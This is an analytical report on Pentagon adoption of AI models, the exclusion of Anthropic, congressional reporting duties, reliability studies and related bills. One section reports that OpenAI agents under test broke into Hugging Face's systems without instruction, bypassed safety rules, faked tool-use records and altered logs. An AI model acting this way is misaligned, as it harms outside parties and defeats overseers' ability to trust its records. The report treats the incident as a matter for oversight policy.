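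According to MeriTalk's summary of a 31 July report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of both parties, Congress could examine the Pentagon's power to designate Anthropic, legislate on sensitive uses of AI, or wait for the courts. Waiting has become less attractive since then. The California court and the D.C. Circuit have ruled on how the Pentagon may treat a supplier, but neither had to decide how much autonomy a weapon should have or what Congress should know about it.

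### What the Pentagon must report

Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons without waiting for a question. The Congressional Research Service describes duties from three successive defence acts:

- Since the fiscal 2024 act, the secretary has had to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
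- The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the Directive.

If the deputy secretary waived the senior review for drones that hunt missile launchers, the Pentagon would have to notify Congress. Members could then ask how the drones had been tested, or try to restrict their funding. But the notice does not give Congress a veto, and the drones might be in use before anyone objected. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a waiver or sent such a notice.

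The yearly report could be even more informative. As of March, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, so members of the defence committees may know something that the public does not.

These duties do not cover the software that has caused much of the recent argument. A program that only suggests targets to an officer needs no senior review, so the Pentagon has no waiver to report to Congress. A report on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover it either. The recurring report that Common Cause requested would cover such a program if it ran on a classified network, and Congress could require that report without deciding whether the program should be legal.

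A required notice can also say very little. Hegseth's notice about Anthropic, which Tiron obtained, ruled out milder measures without discussing any.

### Secrecy and party control

Classification limits what legislators can tell the public, and often what they can learn themselves. The May agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. According to MeriTalk, Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 holds highly restricted classified data. Warren asked Hegseth for unclassified answers as far as practicable, but the Pentagon could instead give the Armed Services Committees a classified briefing. Warren might then know whether a contract allowed a certain weapon but be unable to say so. Someone in Congress may therefore have received an answer even without a public reply.

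The Pentagon has good reason to hide which units use a model and what the model looks for. It has less reason to hide every contract term, as OpenAI has shown by publishing several of its own. For example, disclosing a clause that requires human approval of targets would not reveal where the targets are.

Party control affects whether anyone can insist on an answer. A Democratic committee chair who shared Warren's questions could call a hearing or pursue a subpoena. The companies might be easier to compel than Hegseth, because executive privilege protects the president's deliberations and would not easily cover a supplier's contract. If Hegseth defied a subpoena, the House or Senate could vote to hold him in contempt, but the criminal case would go to a federal prosecutor in Trump's Justice Department. A new chair would still have to keep classified answers secret.

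Even if the contracts were declassified, the Democratic minority would still need Republican votes to issue a subpoena. Those votes are more likely on a question about the safety of American troops than on one about Anthropic. In May, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden and Republican representative Pat Harrigan released information confirming that foreign adversaries use commercial location data to target American troops in war zones. A question about how often a targeting model mistakes an American vehicle for an enemy one might attract similar bipartisan support.

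## Whether AI agents are dependable enough for military work

Pentagon officials often announce how many people use their AI tools but say much less about how often the tools are wrong, so each side of the dispute has had to guess how reliable they are. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, argues that AI helps commanders make better decisions faster. Anthropic and many engineers at its competitors think today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own. Three senior senators want to know whether AI errors have already damaged operations.

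People who judge whether AI agents are dependable enough for military work don't all have the same job in mind. A model that misreads one supply order in a hundred may still be useful, because a clerk can correct the order the next day. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, and the same error rate in choosing targets would have meant 130 attacks on the wrong place if nobody caught the mistakes.

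### From office work to target lists

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference that by late September 2026 about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and roughly half a million used it nearly every day. He also said that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. The same week, Graham (2026) reported a total higher than Mazol's in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two officials may have counted different things, or Mazol's figure may have been out of date.

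Counts of agents vary even more. A senior official said in the spring that staff had built 100,000, while Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the total above half a million. It adds that users made more than 40,000 in the first week, when Stanley had expected a handful. Neither source gives the number still in use, and the counts don't separate minor agents, such as one that formats travel claims, from those on which a whole headquarters relies.

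Most of this is office work. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon task force has been streamlining workflows for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials also using the platform to write reports to Congress. An invented figure in such a report would mislead the lawmakers who are supposed to catch the department's mistakes. Mazol said the Pentagon would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, its most closely guarded projects.

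Errors do more harm in targeting, where the military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley told the conference that Maven had helped the military strike those 13,000 targets, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". His figure works out to about 340 targets a day, well below the rate that Montgomery, the retired admiral, described, though Montgomery may have had the busiest days in mind.

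A count of targets struck measures speed but does not show whether they were the right targets. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This probably saves analysts a great deal of time, but it may also leave them with fewer separate systems for catching errors in Maven's data.

Maven is older than today's language models and does many things without them, so an error in Maven does not necessarily come from a frontier model, let alone an agent.

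### The errors that three senators want investigated

In September Senators Warner, Reed and Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, about two reported failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter at length.

In one case, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the senators and the scholar Kevin Baker both linked the strike to outdated data in a targeting platform. In the other, the military called off an interdiction, or interception operation, because of intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed. That intelligence allegedly contained information that an AI model had made up.

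The senators relied on press reports for both failures and offered no evidence of their own. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

Pentagon investigators preliminarily found that US forces were responsible for the Minab strike and had hit the school by mistake while attacking the base next to it, according to a New York Times report summarised by Common Dreams. Four and a half months after the strike, senators were still demanding the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter of 13 July published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

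An analyst with an old map could have made the same mistake, so none of this shows that a model malfunctioned. Software can still make such an error more dangerous, because officers who receive hundreds of targets a day have little time to check how old each entry is. Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether a person had verified the target. Few people may have been left to do so. According to a letter from Senator Luján's office (2026), Hegseth had reportedly cut the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one full-time employee before the war.

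If the report is accurate, the Pacific case would count more heavily against language models, because a hallucinated statement has no source, whereas outdated data was once true and better record-keeping would fix it. An analyst can catch a hallucination by tracing each claim back to the original intelligence, but that takes up some of the time the model saved. The military called off the operation, so someone may have done this here, but only after the command had sent the intelligence out.

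The senators asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They want the inspectors to examine both cases, check for other serious, undisclosed failures of AI targeting, and publish more of what they find. They also blamed a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance as an obstacle to speed. The letter is not binding, and the Pentagon's inspector general had already turned down several requests from Democrats. It is unclear whether he or his intelligence counterpart has opened an inquiry.

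### What simulated crises can show

Most real failures are classified, so researchers have tested models in invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was accidental.

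No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The most useful result for anyone testing a military system is that performance changed sharply when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Each model played only 12 games, so the exact percentages mean little, but a tester who never set a deadline would have badly misjudged both models.

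*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at CSIS and the data company Scale AI, measured how consistently AI models answer. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

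The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that picked at random from five options would do that about once in 625 prompts, so the answers were far from random. But a general would probably not keep an adviser who changed his mind on more than half of the questions without new information. Some of the variation came from a test setting that makes models vary their wording and choices. A lower setting would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily better.

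Neither experiment resembles what the Pentagon says it does with AI. No official has proposed letting a model run a nuclear crisis, and Jensen and colleagues write that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how people use these models. There was also no correct answer to compare the results with. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The models tested are older than those a unit would install today.

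The studies cannot provide an error rate for Maven or for an agent on a classified network. To measure one, testers would need the installed system, the unit's own data and many cases with a known answer, such as images of vehicles already identified on the ground. The studies do show that one good trial proves little. A unit that tries a model once, without time pressure, and gets a sensible answer could get a different answer to the same question the next day. The testing rules in the Senate committee's defence bill would help only if they required repeated trials under realistic pressure.

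### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models in those studies could only choose from the options they were given, but an agent with software tools can also take steps that nobody has listed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any person telling them to. Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana said the model appeared to have decided that the break-in was the best way to complete its task.

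An independent review in August found that hundreds of agents had organised themselves, bypassed safety rules, faked records of their tool use and altered log files (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

The incident involved an unreleased model in a company's test, so it does not show that an agent on GenAI.mil would do the same. But it casts doubt on two safeguards proposed for military agents. OpenAI argued in February that its own monitoring and staff would catch forbidden uses, but it took a week to notice what its agents were doing on its own computers. The Senate committee's bill relies on records of how a weapon chose its targets, and if an agent can alter those records, investigators need a copy that the agent cannot reach.

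Legislators used the incident to support several measures. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited it when he introduced a bipartisan "kill switch" bill, according to his office. The bill would require developers to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down completely. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with her own bill on frontier AI, warned that the break-in could be the first of a series of worsening accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). In September, ten House members from both parties told their leaders that voluntary reporting by companies was not enough.

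Lieu's bill would require developers to keep a kill switch that they would use on regulators' orders. This would be awkward for the Pentagon, because Michael had justified Anthropic's designation partly by the fear that the company could disable Claude during an operation. The switch might also do little about a copy that the military runs on its own classified computers, because the developer may be unable to reach it.

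Senator Banks told the Treasury secretary that existing oversight might miss models that companies use internally but have not released (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He mentioned that Anthropic's models, too, had inadvertently got into the systems of three outside organisations. He asked how developers planned to contain more capable models and how hard it would be for China to steal them.

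### What the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require

In October Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Gillibrand's June bill on military AI had already called for contractors to quickly report some incidents, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its data, according to Defense One (2026). The new bill has a Republican sponsor and focuses on what the Pentagon should know about its suppliers, without taking up the dispute over autonomous weapons.

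The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules. They would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The four developers that won awards in 2025 would probably be covered, since each award had a ceiling of $200 million, but some might not be if only money spent counts. A small firm that builds a targeting agent for $20 million would be exempt, even though its software may do more dangerous work than a large company's chatbot.

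Each covered company would have to tell the Pentagon:

- how it protects its models, and who has access to their training and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, with which a thief could run a copy);
- any unauthorised access, theft or sabotage involving its models or data;
- suspected incidents that affect the security, integrity or availability of its technology;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted on its own without a prompt or behaved in other worrying ways.

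A company would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that everything it had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

The bill's two sponsors gave different reasons for it. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks wanted to stop insider threats and keep adversaries from stealing American technology. Fox reported that he was specifically concerned about Chinese nationals working in US AI labs. These different reasons help explain why the bill won support from both parties and why so much of it concerns theft.

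Some House members wanted to require less of AI contractors. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon write security guidance for them, but expressly lets them ignore it. The amendment has no $100 million threshold, so the guidance would also cover smaller firms. Fox described Banks's reporting duty as part of the NDAA, but it is unclear whether the negotiated text kept it.

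### Which failures it would have brought to light

The bill fits the Hugging Face break-in best. The agents clearly acted on their own when they attacked another company without instructions, so OpenAI would have had to tell the Pentagon. The seven-day deadline would not have helped much, because it runs from when the company discovers that the problem is material, and Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion by the time OpenAI knew its agents were involved. The final rules would also have to cover unreleased models, a gap Banks had pointed out in August. If they covered only products the Pentagon had bought, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report.

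The Pentagon would have learned more details. A military customer that runs OpenAI's models would want to know how the agents faked their records and whether its version can do the same.

The bill would probably not have exposed the error in Minab. The outdated information was apparently in data that the military used, and a contractor cannot report outdated data it has never seen. Palantir might have had to report a flaw in Maven itself, such as a failure to show officers the age of its data. Palantir's contract ceiling is above $1 billion, so the company would easily pass the threshold if the rules treat it as an AI contractor.

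The false intelligence in the Pacific would also have been hard for a supplier to detect. Developers often cannot see what users ask on classified networks, so the military would have known about the hallucination before the company did. Under the bill, companies give information to the Pentagon, but in this case the Pentagon already had it, while Congress and the public did not.

Military users need a system for reporting failures of that kind. The Senate committee's incident repository would provide one, as would the Pentagon programme that the House Armed Services Committee proposed to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Even then, the three senators would be no better informed than they were in September unless someone outside the Pentagon could read the reports.

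### The risk of waiting

Pentagon officials answer that slow adoption can also get people killed. If an enemy can find and attack a missile launcher in ten minutes and American staff need an hour to do the same, the Americans may lose their launcher and its crew. According to Graham, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Human analysts also make mistakes, especially when they are tired and have thousands of reports to read, so a fair test would compare an AI tool with the people who would otherwise do the work.

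The argument also applies to routine work. In October the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to help manage classified information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that the memorandum behind it blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. If an officer cannot get a document because nobody has reviewed its classification, a model that sorts documents fairly well might solve the problem, but a poor one could reveal a secret.

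A proposed incident-reporting programme with whistleblower protection might lead the Pentagon to test new AI models later and know less about them. In *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, the law firm Wiley warned that companies might hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if they had to report every weakness. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping early reports confidential, but that would somewhat reduce outside scrutiny.

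Still, the need for speed is a much stronger argument against a pause in development than against the Banks–Gillibrand bill. A company can describe a model's odd behaviour within a week without delaying any operation. Repeated testing takes time, but the Pentagon has its own reasons to choose models more carefully. Stanley said in September that people were putting AI "into everything", and that this scared him, mainly because the department lacks the computing capacity. He wanted models that were the right size and "fit for purpose". To find out which models are fit, his office has to measure how well they do each job.

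Outsiders may find it harder to learn the results. In November, after President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office and its website stopped listing most of its senior staff. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed Maven. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied".

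## Whether scrutiny has changed what is deployed

At the start of 2026, the Pentagon ran only Claude in its classified cloud. By September, it had moved most of that work to other companies' models, the clearest change in deployment since February. It did so because Hegseth excluded Anthropic, which had refused his terms. It is harder to tell whether senators, judges, employees or customers have had a similar effect, because they all applied pressure at about the same time and companies rarely explain why they changed a contract or a model.

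### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon took months to carry out its order to remove Anthropic's tools. On 17 March, eleven days after the first removal memorandum, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start replacing the Anthropic tools then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One expert told Air Force Times that the military's continued use of Claude was "the clearest signal" of how much it valued the tool. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

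On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, including everything on the Maven targeting platform. Vincent (2026) quotes him in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* as expecting to finish by the end of the month, in line with the 29 September deadline. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon finished on time.

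Michael also said the move was needed because relying on a single model had been a mistake, since any developer can fall behind its competitors. That reason is unrelated to Anthropic's restrictions, and the Pentagon might well have added OpenAI, Google and xAI for it without a dispute. But it doesn't explain the removal of Claude well, because a department that wants several suppliers would normally keep the one its staff already know. The designation is by far the best explanation for the removal.

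The removal changed the supplier much more than the work. Officers still use Maven to find targets. Michael, who had led the negotiations against Anthropic, said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He gave no figures for accuracy, which matters more than speed if a model is helping to choose targets.

Anthropic has regained the right to sell to civilian federal agencies. Judge Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures she ruled unlawful, including the instruction to every federal agency to cut ties with the company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It is unclear how many civilian agencies have gone back to Claude. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms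 Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The contract that Hegseth cancelled was small compared with Anthropic's growth. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported in November that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At those rates, the contract's $200 million ceiling was under 4% of a year's revenue when Anthropic signed it and about 0.3% a year later. Even these percentages overstate the contract's size, because the ceiling applied to the whole agreement and the Pentagon had not promised to spend it all.

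Anthropic argued in court that the designation had damaged its reputation and barred it from other companies' military work as well as its own. Lin took these wider losses more seriously than the D.C. Circuit did. Contractors reacted within days of Hegseth's announcement. Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, an investor in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten companies in his portfolio had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He said most of them had large defence contracts and so interpreted the requirements strictly.

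Anthropic described the risk again in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, where securities law requires companies to disclose threats to their business. It wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the designation (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). It also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

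Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning is not evidence that the losses have happened. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation, and by about 47% in the third. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but other sales outweighed any loss.

Two other events make the effect difficult to isolate. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company disabled them for all customers until the department relented on 30 June. A business that hesitated to buy Claude that summer may have been more worried about another shutdown than about the Pentagon. The dispute also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement,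 according to MeriTalk's summary of the Congressional Research Service's July report.

### Google's departure from Maven and its return

The best-known case of employees changing a military contract is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Google was helping the Pentagon detect objects in drone video, and thousands of its employees signed a letter asking it to stop. Some resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

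The employee protest is the most likely reason Google left Maven, since the company had shown no sign of leaving before it. But the contract was also fairly easy to give up, because it was small for a company of Google's size and keeping it risked losing engineers whom competitors were eager to hire. The Pentagon continued Maven with Palantir and others. The employees kept Google out of the project for a time, but they did not stop the military from building a targeting system that now has more than 100,000 users.

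Google had returned to large military contracts well before the dispute over Claude. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Competition probably mattered too, because Microsoft and Amazon were selling to the government without such a promise.

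Google employees had less success in 2026 than in 2018. Hundreds of them publicly backed Anthropic's limits, but Google signed its classified agreement in April. The agreement mentions human oversight of autonomous weapons, and the employees may have helped to get those words included, but this is unclear because Google has not published the drafts. They were asking Google to turn down a major customer while its competitors were signing, which was a bigger request than asking it to give up one small project in 2018.

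### Pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI changed its contract faster than Google did, and in a more limited way. On 2 March, within days of announcing the agreement and after public criticism, it published stronger wording on domestic surveillance that covered purchased data, a gap critics had pointed out. This is the best documented case in the dispute of outside pressure changing a contract term.

The Congressional Research Service reported that some users uninstalled ChatGPT because of the agreement, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to respond quickly. OpenAI says both sides had always understood the contract to forbid such surveillance and were only making this explicit. Even if that is true, the criticism probably explains why they did so within days, since they had signed the contract without stating it.

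Caitlin Kalinowski, who managed hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, announced her resignation on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). In a later post she said OpenAI had announced the Pentagon deal before defining the guardrails, which she called "a governance concern first and foremost".

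OpenAI published the amendment five days before she resigned, so her resignation cannot have caused it. The amendment addressed surveillance, one of her two concerns, but left the weapons clause unchanged, and no later change to that clause has become public. Fear of losing other staff over the deal may have influenced OpenAI's managers, but one resignation from a robotics team did not remove the people building its models for the military.

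OpenAI may have changed its terms on surveillance more readily than those on autonomous weapons because Americans could imagine being targets of surveillance and could switch to another chatbot. The people most at risk from a badly designed autonomous weapon are soldiers and foreign civilians, whose objections lead few people to cancel their subscriptions. The Pentagon also had less to lose by accepting limits on surveillance, since it was already saying publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. A ban on autonomous weapons would have prohibited weapons that Pentagon policy allows.

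### What disclosure changed

The Intercept's lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release more about its AI contracts than any senator's letter did, but it is not known to have changed a deployment. The most striking disclosure was a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon removed those words because the company objected, months before any outsider saw them. Publication in September made the companies and the Pentagon explain themselves, and may make the Pentagon more careful about how it words the next contract.

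Anthropic's lawsuits led the government's lawyers to concede in court that Hegseth could not bar military contractors from all business with the company. The concession may have changed little, because the ban was probably unworkable from the start. In its appeal, Anthropic disclosed that Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of its stock. Both are military suppliers, and the Pentagon signed new agreements with them in May. Enforcing the ban literally would have forced Hegseth to choose between punishing Anthropic and keeping two of the country's largest cloud providers as suppliers.

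The dates also suggest that the courts were not the main reason the Pentagon retreated. Amodei read its formal letter of 4 March as covering only the use of Claude in military contracts, and Anthropic did not sue until 9 March. Limits in the procurement laws had apparently forced the retreat by then. The lawsuits turned it into a court order, which Hegseth cannot reverse in another post. That matters to a contractor deciding whether its civilian staff can keep using Claude.

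The effect of disclosure to Congress is harder to judge. The Pentagon has to report waivers of its autonomous weapons review, and an official who knows that a senator will read about a waiver may decide not to ask for one. If no waivers were reported, nobody outside the department could tell whether the rule had deterred officials from asking or they had never needed one.

### How companies adapt models for the military

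Developers have changed their models for government users, mostly because customers complained that the models refused too many requests. The best documented examples are Anthropic's work on refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its Claude Gov version for national security customers. Both came shortly before the dispute in which the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being too restrictive.

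The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil at the end of August, in versions adapted for government use. Neither company has published a full account of how these differ from the consumer versions. A developer can make a model refuse less often without giving up its limits on weapons. For example, a model that answers a bomb disposal team's questions about explosives is more useful to the military but no more autonomous. If OpenAI objected to "minimal refusal rates", as it says it did, it resisted its customer to keep control of its own model, without a senator or court having asked it to.

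Scrutiny has had even less visible effect on testing. The Pentagon compared several companies' models before it replaced Claude, as any change of supplier would have required, but published no results. Officials have since praised the replacements for their speed and popularity. The bills that would require tougher tests are still pending, though some of their provisions may survive in the final defence bill. The Pentagon has not said publicly that it has tightened its tests because of the Minab strike or the break-in at Hugging Face.

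### Weapons and office agents

There is no documented case of the military cancelling, delaying or redesigning an autonomous weapon because of a dispute with an AI developer. One reason may be that few, if any, such weapons used these developers' models. In April, the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon was running a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Hegseth removed Claude from intelligence analysis, planning and target lists, where a person still made the final choice.

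The dispute may still affect future weapons. Under Anthropic's terms, an engineer who wanted to connect the military's best classified model to a group of armed drones would have needed the company's permission. With the models that replaced it, the engineer mostly needs permission from the Pentagon, but still has to build a working weapon and get it through the senior review. It could be years before anyone outside the Pentagon learns whether this change made a difference.

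There is more evidence about office agents, and it shows rapid growth. Hundreds of thousands of staff now use GenAI.mil daily, and neither the lawsuits nor the letters from Congress seem to have slowed adoption. The limits users describe are practical. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access, so other programs could not use its models, and said, "I can't build agents". The official paid for Claude privately and estimated that 20 minutes with it at home did as much as four hours on government systems.

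This seems to contradict the Pentagon's count of 100,000 or more agents, and in July its GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official may have lacked access that others had, or may have meant agents that can work inside email and other software. Many of the agents the Pentagon counted might be little more than saved instructions for a chatbot. In either case, a security office that keeps agents out of people's inboxes limits what they can do more than any public contract clause does.

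### Whether other suppliers learned to comply

Critics of the designation argue that other companies learned from it to accept "any lawful use". According to MeriTalk, the Congressional Research Service cited a letter to congressional committees arguing that serious founders and investors could not rely on such a market. By May, eight companies had signed agreements for lawful use, and none of them had publicly held out as Anthropic did. Another explanation is that they wanted the business and would have signed anyway.

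The dates support the alternative for at least the three developers that received awards alongside Anthropic in 2025. Hegseth ordered the new contract language on 9 January. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February the Pentagon was pressing all four developers to accept "all lawful purposes".

| Company | Before the designation on 27 February | Classified agreement |
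|---|---|---|
| xAI | Agreed to military use of Grok on classified systems | 23 February |
| OpenAI | Spent months considering "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil, then joined the platform | Announced within a day of the designation |
| Google | Dropped its weapons promise in February 2025 and signed an earlier Pentagon agreement in November | Reported in late April |

xAI had agreed before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, so the designation cannot have taught it anything. OpenAI is a less certain case. It knew that the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, and Kalinowski's complaint about haste suggests that it wanted to sign while its competitor was in trouble. But a company that had already spent months considering the same terms for a less sensitive platform did not need much persuading. It also went back for stronger surveillance wording three days after Hegseth's announcement, which it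 would hardly have done if it thought that any request for limits would get it blacklisted. What it did not do was reject the "all lawful purposes" term itself.

Google had more time than OpenAI to learn from Anthropic's experience. Its terms appear weaker than OpenAI's, since it reportedly has to adjust its filters at the government's request, and the agreements announced in May mention only lawful use. Companies could have become afraid to bargain, or the Pentagon could have been in a stronger position. In February it urgently needed a replacement for Claude, but by late April it had OpenAI and xAI and could wait for better terms from other companies.

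Microsoft opposed some military uses of AI in its March court brief but signed an agreement for "lawful operational use" in May. It may have been afraid of Hegseth, or it may have thought the law already ruled out the uses it opposed. Its main business with the Pentagon is software and cloud services, so it also had more to lose from a quarrel than Anthropic did and fewer models of its own to restrict.

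The designation therefore probably did little to make the large developers accept the Pentagon's basic term, though it may have discouraged some of them from asking for stronger exceptions. It is likely to influence smaller suppliers more. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract and still multiplied its revenue twelvefold in a year, so another frontier developer could conclude that it can afford to refuse. A start-up that sells mainly to the military could not survive the same exclusion, and would have good reason to leave any limits out of its first draft contract.
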